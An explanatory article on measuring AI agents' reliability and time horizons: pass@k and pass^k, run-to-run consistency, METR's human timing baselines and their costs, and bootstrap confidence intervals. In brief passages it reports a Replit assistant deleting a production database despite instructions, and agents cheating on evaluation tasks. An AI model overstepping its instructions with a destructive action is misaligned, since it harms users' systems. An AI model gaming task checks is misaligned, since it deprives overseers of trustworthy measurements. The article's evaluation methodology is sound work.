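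On longer tasks, an agent may fail on some runs or on all of them, depending on the cause. If it fails because of random mistakes, each extra hour of work adds chances to make one, and results should vary more from run to run. If it fails because the task requires something it can't do, every run should fail. Both kinds of failure can occur on a multi-day task, so only repeated runs can show which is more common.

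Some tasks that agents never pass may be faulty. Before publishing τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few or no successes. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues still found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. A faulty task makes failures look consistent and caps pass@k, however many runs the evaluator pays for.

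Larger collections of runs exist for shorter tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models in 12 configurations, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of an agent on each of 87 tasks. The last two columns of the table below show what each agent would have scored if it had the same chance of success on every task.

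| Agent | pass@1 | pass^5 | pass@5 | pass^5 with equal chances | pass@5 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 15.5% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 88% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 49.1% | 76.2% | 10% | 99% |
| Agent in *A Trust Layer*, 87 tasks | 19.3% | 13.8% | 27.6% | 0.03% | 66% |

All three agents are far more consistent across runs than they would be if every task had the same chance of success, but none is close to always passing or always failing each task. Of the 24 tasks that the third agent passed at least once, it failed 12 on at least one other run.

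Bjarnason and colleagues also tried to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word. The results still varied, because rounding errors and how servers process requests can change which word ranks first. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. The best and worst of ten runs in the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points on the full suite. For DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on 500 tasks. By the variance formula, the same randomness on 31 tasks would produce a standard deviation of 6 points.

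How consistently an agent scores across repeated runs depends on both the agent and the task. In *A Trust Layer*, agents repeated 50 tasks, and each agent's score varied between runs on 18% to 46% of them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks in three groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the "C-stop" group, where its pass^3 equalled its pass@3. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on C-stop and steadier on the "A-go" group, while Claude Sonnet 5 was erratic on A-go and steadier on C-stop. On the 18 tasks in the third group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best agent passed only two tasks on all three attempts.

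In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer models are more consistent. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each GAIA task and on each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that passed the audit. They measured each task's consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 when all runs agree and approaches 0 as the split between successes and failures becomes more even. Consistency was low for all the models and had improved little, although success rates had risen a great deal.

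Their consistency measure gives an agent that always fails a task the same score as one that always passes it. This may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones. A model's consistency score can also fall as the model improves, if it starts to sometimes pass tasks it used to fail every time. The measure slightly overstates consistency, because a model that passes a task half the time gets an average score of 0.2 from five runs instead of zero. The main finding still holds that models with much higher success rates often give different results on the same task.

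An evaluator can test whether a new agent is more reliable than an old one by comparing them task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) classifies a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, then applies McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks that gained this status with the number that lost it. The test has little power with only a few long tasks. Even if no task lost the status, at least six would have to gain it for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper also uses a test based on the number of successes for each task, which can detect an improvement from two successes in six runs to five.

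### A model of agreement between runs

Statisticians often describe data of this kind with the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each task has its own success rate, p, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Given p, the runs are independent. The average success rate, m, and the correlation between two runs of the same task, κ, determine the distribution. The correlation κ equals the between-task share of the total variance from the previous section. It ranges from zero, when every task has the same success rate, to one, when the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task.

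Writing φ for (1 − κ)/κ, the model gives

pass^k = m × (mφ + 1)/(φ + 1) × (mφ + 2)/(φ + 2) × … × (mφ + k − 1)/(φ + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a run succeeds given that all earlier runs did. With m = 0.5 and κ = 0.7, the first run has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 85% after one success and 96% after five, because a task that the agent keeps passing is probably easy for it. Replacing m with 1 − m gives the chance that all k runs fail, and pass@k is one minus that chance.

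The model fits the SWE-bench results fairly well. With a κ of about 0.7, it reproduces Devstral-2's observed pass^5 and predicts a pass@5 of 77%, close to the observed 76.2%. With a κ of about 0.56, it reproduces DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 but predicts a pass@5 of 56%, about three points too high. METR's description of GPT-5 corresponds to a κ of about 0.7, and Cotra's counts correspond to about 0.5 if "reliably" means six out of six.

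Nguyen and Fithian use the same distribution inside a larger model, in which m depends on the agent and the task's difficulty. Their fit gives each run less weight when an agent has many runs on the same task.

The model also shows how much retrying changes a time horizon. If κ is 0.7 at every task length, the agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in six runs on tasks that take humans about 36 hours, nearly a working week. It has a 50% chance of succeeding in all six runs on tasks that take humans about 4 hours. With κ at 0.5, these task lengths are about 69 hours and 2 hours, and with independent runs they would be about 400 hours and 22 minutes. A claim that an agent can do week-long tasks therefore means little without the number of attempts.

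These calculations go no further than six runs per task. Predicting pass@k for a k larger than the number of runs made is much riskier. The one-third pattern and a beta distribution with m = 0.5 and κ = 2/3 have the same pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3, so an evaluator who made three runs per task could not tell them apart even with unlimited tasks. Yet pass@100 is 67% for the one-third pattern and 85% for the beta distribution, because the beta distribution has very hard tasks but no impossible ones.

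*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that the standard formula for pass@k is "not an extrapolation model". Extrapolating to more runs than were made requires assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates across tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution to predict pass@k for large k. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds a group of tasks with a success rate of exactly zero. For evaluations with few runs, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions, which can represent separate clusters of easy and hard tasks. A suite of 31 long tasks with six runs each offers little basis for choosing between these shapes.

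### When pass@k is a fair measure of multi-day work

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k results is good, whether or not anyone could tell which one. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and they used the hidden tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program with the highest average probability under the model, it solved 44.5%, a gain only about a sixth as large.

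The check also has to be accurate, because retrying gives it more chances to accept a bad result. Suppose a check accepts every good result but also accepts 10% of bad ones, and the agent's success rates follow the one-third pattern. With one run per task, 9% of the accepted results are bad. If the agent retries until the check accepts a result, up to a limit of six attempts, 23% are bad. Most of these come from the impossible tasks, where the check has a 47% chance of accepting a bad result within six attempts. METR found that agents' scores fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, so a false acceptance rate of 10% is hardly pessimistic.

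Checking a result takes little work when the task comes with a good set of tests, for example when a program must produce the same output as an existing one, but it takes much more when a person has to read a week's worth of code or analysis. Reviewing six candidate results may then take longer than repairing one flawed result, and the pass@6 score doesn't account for the reviewer's time.

Running the agent k times also multiplies the computing bill by k, though stopping at the first accepted result reduces the bill. With the one-third pattern, a perfect check and a limit of six runs, the agent makes about three runs per task on average and solves 66% of the tasks instead of 50%. Each additional task solved takes about 12 extra runs, mostly on tasks that the agent can never pass. At an illustrative $5,000 per run, that is about $62,000 per additional task. This may still be cheaper than paying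 a person for a month-long project, but not for a day's work.

The same computing budget can be used for one long run or several short ones. Several short runs are better when failures come from an unlucky start, because each run begins afresh. They don't help if the limit on each run is too short to finish the task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives such limits as one possible reason why some tasks have a success rate of zero. A longer run also lets an agent check its work and start again when something fails, so the pass@1 of a long run may already include much of the benefit of retrying. An evaluator comparing the two approaches should therefore use the same total computing budget for each and give the agent the same tests.

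Pass@k does not account for harm done by failed runs. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A second attempt would not have started from the same state. An agent can retry freely on a separate copy of the code, but not when it is issuing refunds or changing a live system. Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that the reliability an agent needs should rise with its autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does.

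Evaluators also use pass@k to find out what an agent can do at all. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions the agent can produce but does not produce consistently. It also warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent could do after more training. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, pass@k may be the most relevant measure, because an attacker may need only one success and can usually tell when an attempt has worked.

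The settings that produce the best pass@k may not be the best for a single attempt. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since a more varied set of programs is more likely to include a correct one. A developer who reports pass@1 at one temperature and pass@100 at another is in effect reporting results for two different agents.

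Pass^k suits work that recurs in nearly the same form, such as a monthly financial report. A company that commissions a single three-day project needs to know pass@1. If it commissions eight different projects, pass^8 doesn't give the chance that all eight succeed. With the one-third pattern, an agent has a 33.5% chance of succeeding on all eight runs of one randomly chosen task, but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding on eight different tasks chosen independently.

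## Timed human attempts and what they cost

An agent's horizon is stated in hours of human work, so errors in the tasks' human times cause errors in the horizon. The most direct way to measure how long a task takes is to pay skilled people to do it and time them. Evaluators call each timed attempt a baseline. METR has collected hundreds of baselines, but only five tasks of eight hours or more in its TH1.1 suite have measured times.

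### How METR times people

The tasks in TH1 came from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in 46 families, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The third collection supplied 66 single-step tasks lasting seconds. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and 558 of those attempts were at HCAST or RE-Bench tasks.

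The people who made those 558 attempts were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, though METR did not require credentials. In a recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR told applicants that it would judge their skill on a paid trial task lasting between 15 minutes and eight hours.

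On an HCAST task, contractors work in the same computing environment as the agents and try to reach a target score. They may search the internet but not use language models, and they can stop the clock for breaks. METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. The notice offered $100 an hour plus two bonuses based on the average time people take to finish the task. Everyone who succeeds gets $50 per hour of that average, and the fastest gets another $100 per hour of it. If three people finish a task in an average of six hours, each earns a $300 bonus and the fastest earns another $600.

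About 460 human attempts on HCAST tasks produced 286 successes, and METR drops the failures. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean of the successful times for two reasons. Different people's times on the same task roughly follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), and the geometric mean predicted agents' results better than the ordinary mean.

In RE-Bench, contractors had eight hours to score as high as they could on a task, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and made the pass mark harder for agents to reach. The human time of eight hours for a RE-Bench task is therefore a time limit, and nobody measured how long a person would need to reach the pass mark.

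### Few long tasks have a measured time

In TH1, 148 of 169 tasks had baselines, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. But according to METR, only six of the 14 long tasks in TH1 had measured times, and only five of the 31 in TH1.1.

The five measured long tasks are probably the RE-Bench ones, because TH1.1 contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, all with a fixed time of eight hours, and METR paid contractors for at most eight hours on any one task. If so, their times were fixed rather than measured, and TH1.1 has no baseline showing how long a person takes to finish a task of more than eight hours.

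A researcher bases each time estimate on people's test runs of the task and on measured times for similar tasks, sometimes with an expert's help. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that at least one person had completed each task, although many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser rules.

Rein told AXRP that long baselines are scarce because long tasks require more specialised people, who cost more and fail more often. Very few tasks in METR's suite severely penalise a single mistake, partly because baselines for such tasks would cost more to collect.

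### Why the times may be too short or too long

Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or give up. An eight-hour limit makes this bias much worse for long tasks. Suppose people's times on a task are log-normal, with the spread METR has measured (given below), and everyone must stop after eight hours.

| Median time with no limit | Share who finish in 8 hours | Geometric mean of successful times |
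|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 40 hours | 2% | 6.0 hours |

A task that takes a working day and one that takes a 40-hour week end up with similar recorded times. In practice, nobody would be likely to finish the longer task, and METR would use an estimate instead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of the tasks, also objects that a task taking anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and one taking anywhere from 1 to 100 hours would get about the same baseline time if someone finished each.

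Many people stopped before the limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. But not every failure is evidence that a task was difficult. Some contractors lacked a particular skill the task needed, some seem to have got bored, and sometimes the equipment failed. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failed attempts but warn that this may make the times for long tasks too low.

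Kwa and colleagues also fitted the usual curve to the contractors' results, as though the contractors were an AI agent. The contractors' 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although they could be paid for up to eight. The researchers blame the incentives and do not treat the figure as a real human horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing agents with these imperfect human success rates is still better than requiring the same success rate at every task length. It does seem unfair to require 50% success from an agent on a task that most professionals abandon, but the human success rate depends on how much the contractors are paid to persist, so a different bonus scheme would produce a different standard.

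Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, offers a compromise. It would treat an attempt abandoned after six hours as evidence that the person needed more than six. Rein mentioned this option but thought it would take more people per task. The standard version also assumes that people who quit would otherwise have taken about as long as those still working, which is doubtful when contractors quit because they see that a lot of work remains.

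METR staff match contractors to tasks by hand, according to expertise, which could shorten the times further. If the strongest people get the hardest tasks, those tasks will look shorter than they would for a typical contractor. ErnestScribbler writes that this could bias the estimated rate of progress, since only the newer agents succeed on the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

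People take longer when they lack context. METR's contractors were much slower than its maintainers, partly because they had to learn the tools used in its code. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up port forwarding. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time.

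The contractors' times can still help predict whether an agent will succeed, because agents also start without context. Agents' results on METR's own code were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. New baselines may also take longer than old ones, because engineers who are now used to AI tools may be slower when METR forbids those tools.

The HCAST contributor trusts the estimated times even less than the baselines. No contractor completed the contributor's task under baseline conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor insists that the report was honest but is uneasy about the incentive. The contributor also points out that METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

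In early 2024, METR's *Bounty* offered task writers a base price of three times the estimated cost of paying someone to complete the task. A ten-hour task at $100 an hour earned $3,000, or $4,500 with a bonus for covering a priority area. This pricing encouraged people to write long tasks, which METR wanted, but also to overstate their length.

If baseline times are too short for the easier tasks and estimated times are too long for the harder ones, the time scale is stretched and agents seem to improve faster than they do. The contributor refitted the 2025 data without the estimated tasks and found almost no change in the trend, perhaps because agents failed most of those tasks. The contributor warned that the errors could matter more for later agents. This is now a concern because agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 solve many of the long tasks.

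One of the paper's authors replied to the post without defending the estimates in detail, writing that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselines and had made about as few tasks as would give acceptable error bars. The author wished that every task had a baseline but expected METR to switch to a different way of arguing for safety before it could collect them. A second author said the team was more confident in an exponential trend than in any exact horizon.

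### How far off one measurement can be

METR estimated the random error in human task times, both those from baselines and those estimated by researchers. It compared different people's successful times on the same task and found that 80% of single baselines fall within about a factor of three of the task's true time. It then looked at tasks where a researcher had estimated the time before anyone completed a successful baseline, and found that 80% of estimates fall within about a factor of four.

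In logarithms, the standard deviation is 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging the logarithms of m independent baselines, which is what the geometric mean does, reduces the error to

SD(ln t) = 0.78/√m

The next table converts this into factors.

| Source of the human time | Log standard deviation | 80% within a factor of | 95% within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
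| 1 successful baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

When a task is estimated to take 20 hours, the 80% range for its time is about 5 to 77 hours. The range narrows to 11 to 36 hours if three successful attempts average 20 hours. Measuring a task's time to within a factor of 1.5 with 95% confidence would take about 15 successful attempts, which nobody is likely to pay for on a week-long task.

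The formula is probably too optimistic for long tasks. METR could measure the spread only among people who succeeded, which leaves out slow attempts that ended in failure. The figure for estimates comes from tasks that somebody completed under baseline conditions, which excludes most long tasks. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all the attempts share, such as the effect of the eight-hour limit.

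Extreme times are also more common than a log-normal distribution would produce. Korenblit, a data science student who analysed METR's public records, found that a distribution with heavier tails fitted the baselines much better. One very slow person can therefore greatly shift the average of two or three attempts, even if it is a geometric mean. The median would be more resistant, but not with only one or two successes.

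Random error also makes the longest tasks in a suite look longer than they are. A task can end up at the top of the list because it really takes 30 hours, or because it takes 12 and someone overestimated. METR expects that most of its longest tasks are overestimates for this reason. This bias is in the opposite direction to the bias from dropping failures, and nobody knows which is larger for tasks of several days.

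### What it would cost to time multi-day tasks

A simple model gives the cost of baselines for a new suite:

cost = tasks × successes per task × hours × hourly pay ÷ completion rate

Dividing the cost of the successful attempts by the completion rate accounts for failed attempts, assuming they take as long as successful ones. Thirty 40-hour tasks with three successes each, at $100 an hour and a 50% completion rate, would cost $720,000. With the same number of successes, hourly rate and completion rate, thirty 160-hour tasks, each about a month of work, would cost $2.88 million.

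METR advertises $100 an hour as a base rate and pays bonuses on top of it. Six attempts at one 40-hour task cost $24,000 in base pay, $6,000 for three success bonuses and $4,000 for the speed bonus, or $34,000 in all. Thirty such tasks cost $1.02 million, or $4.08 million if each takes 160 hours. Both totals come to about $142 per hour worked, close to the $143.61 that Kwa and colleagues used as the hourly cost of a Google engineer.

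| Baselines for 30 tasks, three successes each | 40-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 7,200 | 28,800 |
| Base pay only | $720,000 | $2.88 million |
| With METR's bonuses | $1.02 million | $4.08 million |

The completion rate is the least certain number in the model. If only a quarter of attempts succeeded, base pay for the 40-hour tasks would double to $1.44 million. If half succeeded and failed attempts ended halfway through on average, base pay would fall to $540,000. Contractors who give up quickly save the evaluator money but cause the bias described above. Paying them to keep going makes the measured times more accurate but raises the cost of each failed attempt.

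Thirty tasks are also too few to estimate a horizon precisely. A factor-of-two interval at a slope of 0.6 requires 89 tasks. If each task takes 40 hours, timing them would cost $2.1 million in base pay, or $3.0 million with bonuses. By comparison, Rein guessed that the HCAST baselines had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Evaluators also have to wait for the results. The 7,200 hours for the 40-hour suite are nearly three times all the human work behind TH1. Twenty part-time contractors working 16 hours a week would need 22 weeks to complete them, and 90 weeks to complete the hours for the 160-hour tasks. In January 2026, METR estimated that agents' horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, horizons would double almost five times in 90 weeks, and the tasks might have become too easy for agents before the timing was finished. More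 contractors would shorten the wait, if METR could find enough people with the right skills who are willing to work on one test problem for a month.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between timing each task more accurately and having more tasks. Under the bounty's pricing, a 40-hour task costs $12,000 to build, and each successful baseline costs $8,000 in base pay. A budget of $1.08 million buys 30 tasks with three successful baselines each, or 54 tasks with one each. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the interval around the horizon estimate, including both sampling variance and variance in the human times, extends by a factor of 3.3 in either direction with 30 tasks and 2.5 with 54.

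Adding tasks improves the horizon estimate more than timing extra human successes on each task, because the outcome of an agent's run is a far noisier indicator of the horizon than the recorded human time. The calculation assumes that timing errors are independent across tasks, and with only one success per task, an evaluator can't tell whether the person was unusually fast or had found a shortcut. Still, an evaluator who can afford three successes per task should probably spend much of that money on more tasks.

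The bounty price may understate the cost of building tasks. Rein said creating them was the most expensive and difficult part of the work, even compared with paying people to attempt them. METR has to invent a task or adapt one from real work, then check that it can be scored fairly.

### Cheaper substitutes

#### Expert estimates

Asking an expert how long a task would take costs very little. An estimate has a log standard deviation of 1.05, compared with 0.78 for a baseline, so it gives slightly more than half as much information. Combining one of each, weighted by precision, reduces the error to 0.63, which is not much worse than the 0.55 from two baselines. Without any baselines, the same $1.08 million would pay for 90 tasks, and the interval for the 40-hour horizon would narrow to a factor of 2.1.

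Baselines are still useful because that calculation assumes the estimates are wrong in different directions. If the experts consistently expect week-long tasks to take twice as long as they do, every horizon will also be twice as long as it should be, and adding tasks won't correct it. An evaluator can check for such a shared error by timing people on a random sample of the estimated tasks. Getting one success on each of ten tasks would show the average error to within a factor of about 1.7 at 80% confidence. This would cost $80,000 in base pay if each task takes 40 hours.

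Shared errors do occur. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, and these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs labelled as one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate. Six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the contractors had less preparation than the estimates assume. Still, the estimates were much further off for the short repairs than for the long ones, and an error of that kind would change the slope as well as the horizon.

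Language models can also estimate how long a task would take a person. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used one to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code. The model's estimates could be checked against only 34 known times. Epoch AI used several such estimates to gauge the human effort behind the software for OpenAI's current Codex programming tool. Because individual estimates were noisy, it took the median and sorted the results into broad groups. These methods can handle thousands of tasks, but they need to be checked against human times on long tasks, and almost no such times are available.

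#### Records of past projects

Companies already have projects that took people weeks, and someone else has paid for the work. Rein named collecting tasks from this existing work as one way for METR to keep extending its measurements. These tasks are also more realistic than invented ones.

Recorded times from past projects are harder to use. The original team usually knew the project well, so their hours are not comparable with a contractor's. The contractor slowdown that METR measured on its own code varied too much from one repair to the next to give a reliable conversion. A project's records may also include meetings, interruptions and changes of plan that are not part of the agent's task. On recent projects, the team may have used AI.

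The time needed to reproduce everything in a finished repository also overstates the human work that AI replaced because, as Epoch AI points out, engineers without AI would often have built less, or something different. This matters less for a test task, where the agent's assignment is fixed, but the assignment should cover what the original team set out to build, not every feature it happened to add.

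#### Timing parts of a task

An evaluator could split a 40-hour task into five parts that each fit in an eight-hour working day, have different people do each part, and add up their times. If 80% of people finish each part, only 33% would finish all five. By the cost formula, a complete set of times for the five parts would cost $5,000, compared with about $12,200 for one person to do the whole task.

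Each person who takes over part of a task has to learn what the task is about. On RE-Bench, people accomplished little in the first two hours, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*. If each new person loses two hours, splitting a 40-hour task among five people adds eight hours, two for each person after the first, and makes the task look 20% longer. An evaluator could correct for that. Because people start slowly, timing only the first few hours and extrapolating would also greatly overstate the total.

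The larger problem is that whoever writes the five assignments has already done part of the work by deciding how the solution should fit together. A person starting on part four also needs a correct version of parts one to three, so somebody has to complete the task first. In its bounty rules, METR asked testers to log their progress every half hour and save intermediate versions so that later attempts could start partway through.

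Adding up the times for a task's parts works best when the task consists of separate steps, such as porting ten independent modules. It is least reliable when early choices cause trouble days later, because the people timed on the later parts start from a sound version and never have to repair their own earlier mistakes.

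## Confidence intervals in published time horizons

METR publishes each time horizon with a 95% confidence interval. At first, the interval usually ran from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. By February 2026, the upper limit for the strongest agent was more than five times the estimate and much longer than the longest task in the suite.

### How METR calculates an interval

METR cannot write hundreds of new tasks just to see how much a horizon changes. It uses the bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for the unlimited supply of tasks and draws new samples from it. METR's version is called hierarchical because it draws at three levels. For each agent, a program does the following:

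1. It draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in TH1.1, putting each one back before the next draw. Some families come up several times and others not at all.
2. From each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. From each of those tasks, it draws runs in the same way.
4. It recalculates the family weights, fits the logistic curve to the new sample and records the 50% horizon.
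5. It repeats all this thousands of times and sorts the recorded horizons. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

Kwa and colleagues resampled the task families 10,000 times. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the families on average, so the spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to write. Drawing whole families keeps similar tasks together. Drawing all 228 tasks separately would make the interval too narrow.

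Drawing at three levels counts some of the randomness twice. Each task's results already include chance variation from its runs, and redrawing the runs adds more. In the one-third pattern, with six runs per task, this widens the interval by about 3%. Redrawing tasks within families also widens it, by about 8% for families of three with a correlation of 0.5. Both effects are small, and they partly offset the tendency of bootstrap intervals to be too narrow in small samples.

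The interval leaves out uncertainty from anything that stays the same in all 10,000 repetitions, including errors in the human times. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals widened by only 14%, because the choice of tasks already contributes so much uncertainty.

The program also fits a logistic curve every time. METR (2026) says it keeps such a simple curve partly to limit computation, since reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 fits, mostly for the intervals. Before publishing a result, METR has several people review runs in which the agent may have cheated and rescore them if necessary. The interval does not include uncertainty about their decisions either.

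Most importantly, the interval is based only on samples of METR's tasks, so it does not account for differences between these software problems and the work people do in their jobs.

### What 17 more long tasks changed

In January 2026, METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for some of the agents that METR measured on both suites. The ratio is the upper limit of the confidence interval divided by the lower limit.

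| Agent | TH1 | Ratio | TH1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5, 10.3] | 4.1 | 3.5 [1.6, 6.9] | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 [28, 94] | 3.4 | 60 [32, 106] | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44, 144] | 3.3 | 101 [58, 170] | 2.9 |
| o3 | 94 [48, 165] | 3.4 | 121 [74, 201] | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68, 281] | 4.1 | 214 [117, 480] | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110, 1,268] | 11.5 | 320 [170, 729] | 4.3 |

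Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval narrowed by far the most. Its upper limit fell from 21 hours to 12, although its estimated horizon rose. On a log scale, the interval shrank by 40%, slightly more than the 33% expected from the square-root rule when the number of tasks rises from 14 to 31. The added long tasks made little difference for agents with horizons of an hour or less. GPT-5's interval did not narrow either, perhaps because its estimate rose by 55%, closer to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

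METR switched its evaluation software at the same time, from its own program, Vivaria, to the open-source Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software. The interval was 106 to 1,258 minutes, almost the same as before, so the narrowing came from the change in tasks.

### Why the upper limit grows first

The improvement did not last long. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, as METR's Joel Becker recalled in an interview, then lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes in March after correcting the curve fitting. Cotra gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from less than half the estimate to 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated.

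An agent's successes keep the lower limit of its confidence interval from falling, and its failures keep the upper limit from rising. Opus 4.6 succeeded many times, on tasks of every length up to a day or more, but had few consistent failures on long tasks. By Cotra's count, there were only five it never solved among the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours.

Suppose, ignoring families, that the program draws 19 tasks with replacement from these 19. A sample contains five unsolved tasks on average, counting repeats, but about 2.4% of samples contain one or none. With so few failures, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. The upper limit is the horizon that only 2.5% of samples exceed, so these samples largely determine it. In about 4% of samples, nine or more of the draws are unsolved tasks. That lowers the horizon, but the agent's successes on shorter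 tasks keep it from falling very far.

The shape of the curve adds to the imbalance. If an agent's success rate at some shorter length t₀ is p₀, the curve puts its horizon at

h = t₀(p₀/(1 − p₀))^(1/β)

Lowering the slope changes the horizon more than raising the slope by the same amount, because the slope is in the denominator of the exponent. The example agent, with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks. If that success rate stayed the same, the horizon would be 7.7 hours with a slope of 0.8 and 29 hours with a slope of 0.4.

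Tasks well above the horizon would prevent such shallow fits, but TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. As METR notes, the right-hand end of the curve is therefore not meaningfully constrained. The upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 comes from extending the logistic curve to more than twice the length of the longest task.

Single tasks also have a large influence on the estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. Lee points out that when a conventional test saturates, scores bunch together just below the maximum, so the test looks precise even though it no longer separates the models. METR's interval widens instead, which at least makes the problem visible.

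On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview together with the 16-hour notice. A 16-hour threshold can be reasonable even for a suite with 30-hour tasks, because the tasks above the threshold span less than one doubling of length. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass 41% of even the 30-hour tasks, so its success rate would barely fall below one half within the suite.

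A horizon above 16 hours on TH1.1 is best read as a lower bound. Several successes on day-long tasks are good evidence that an agent's horizon is longer than two hours, but they give little indication of whether it is 20 hours or 100. For its next published results, in November, METR used the new suite, TH2.

### Overlapping intervals do not show that two agents are equal

Checking whether two agents' confidence intervals overlap, as people often do, is too strict a test of whether one agent is better, even if the agents attempted separate sets of tasks. It is much too strict when both attempted the same tasks.

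Let s be the standard error of each agent's ln h, and let ρ again be the correlation between the two estimates. The intervals stop overlapping when the two values of ln h are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)), so a difference is statistically significant once it exceeds

1.96s√(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose each confidence interval extends a factor of two in either direction. The intervals then overlap until one horizon is four times the other. But the difference is statistically significant at a ratio of 2.7 if the estimates are uncorrelated, and at a ratio of 1.7 if their correlation ρ is 0.7.

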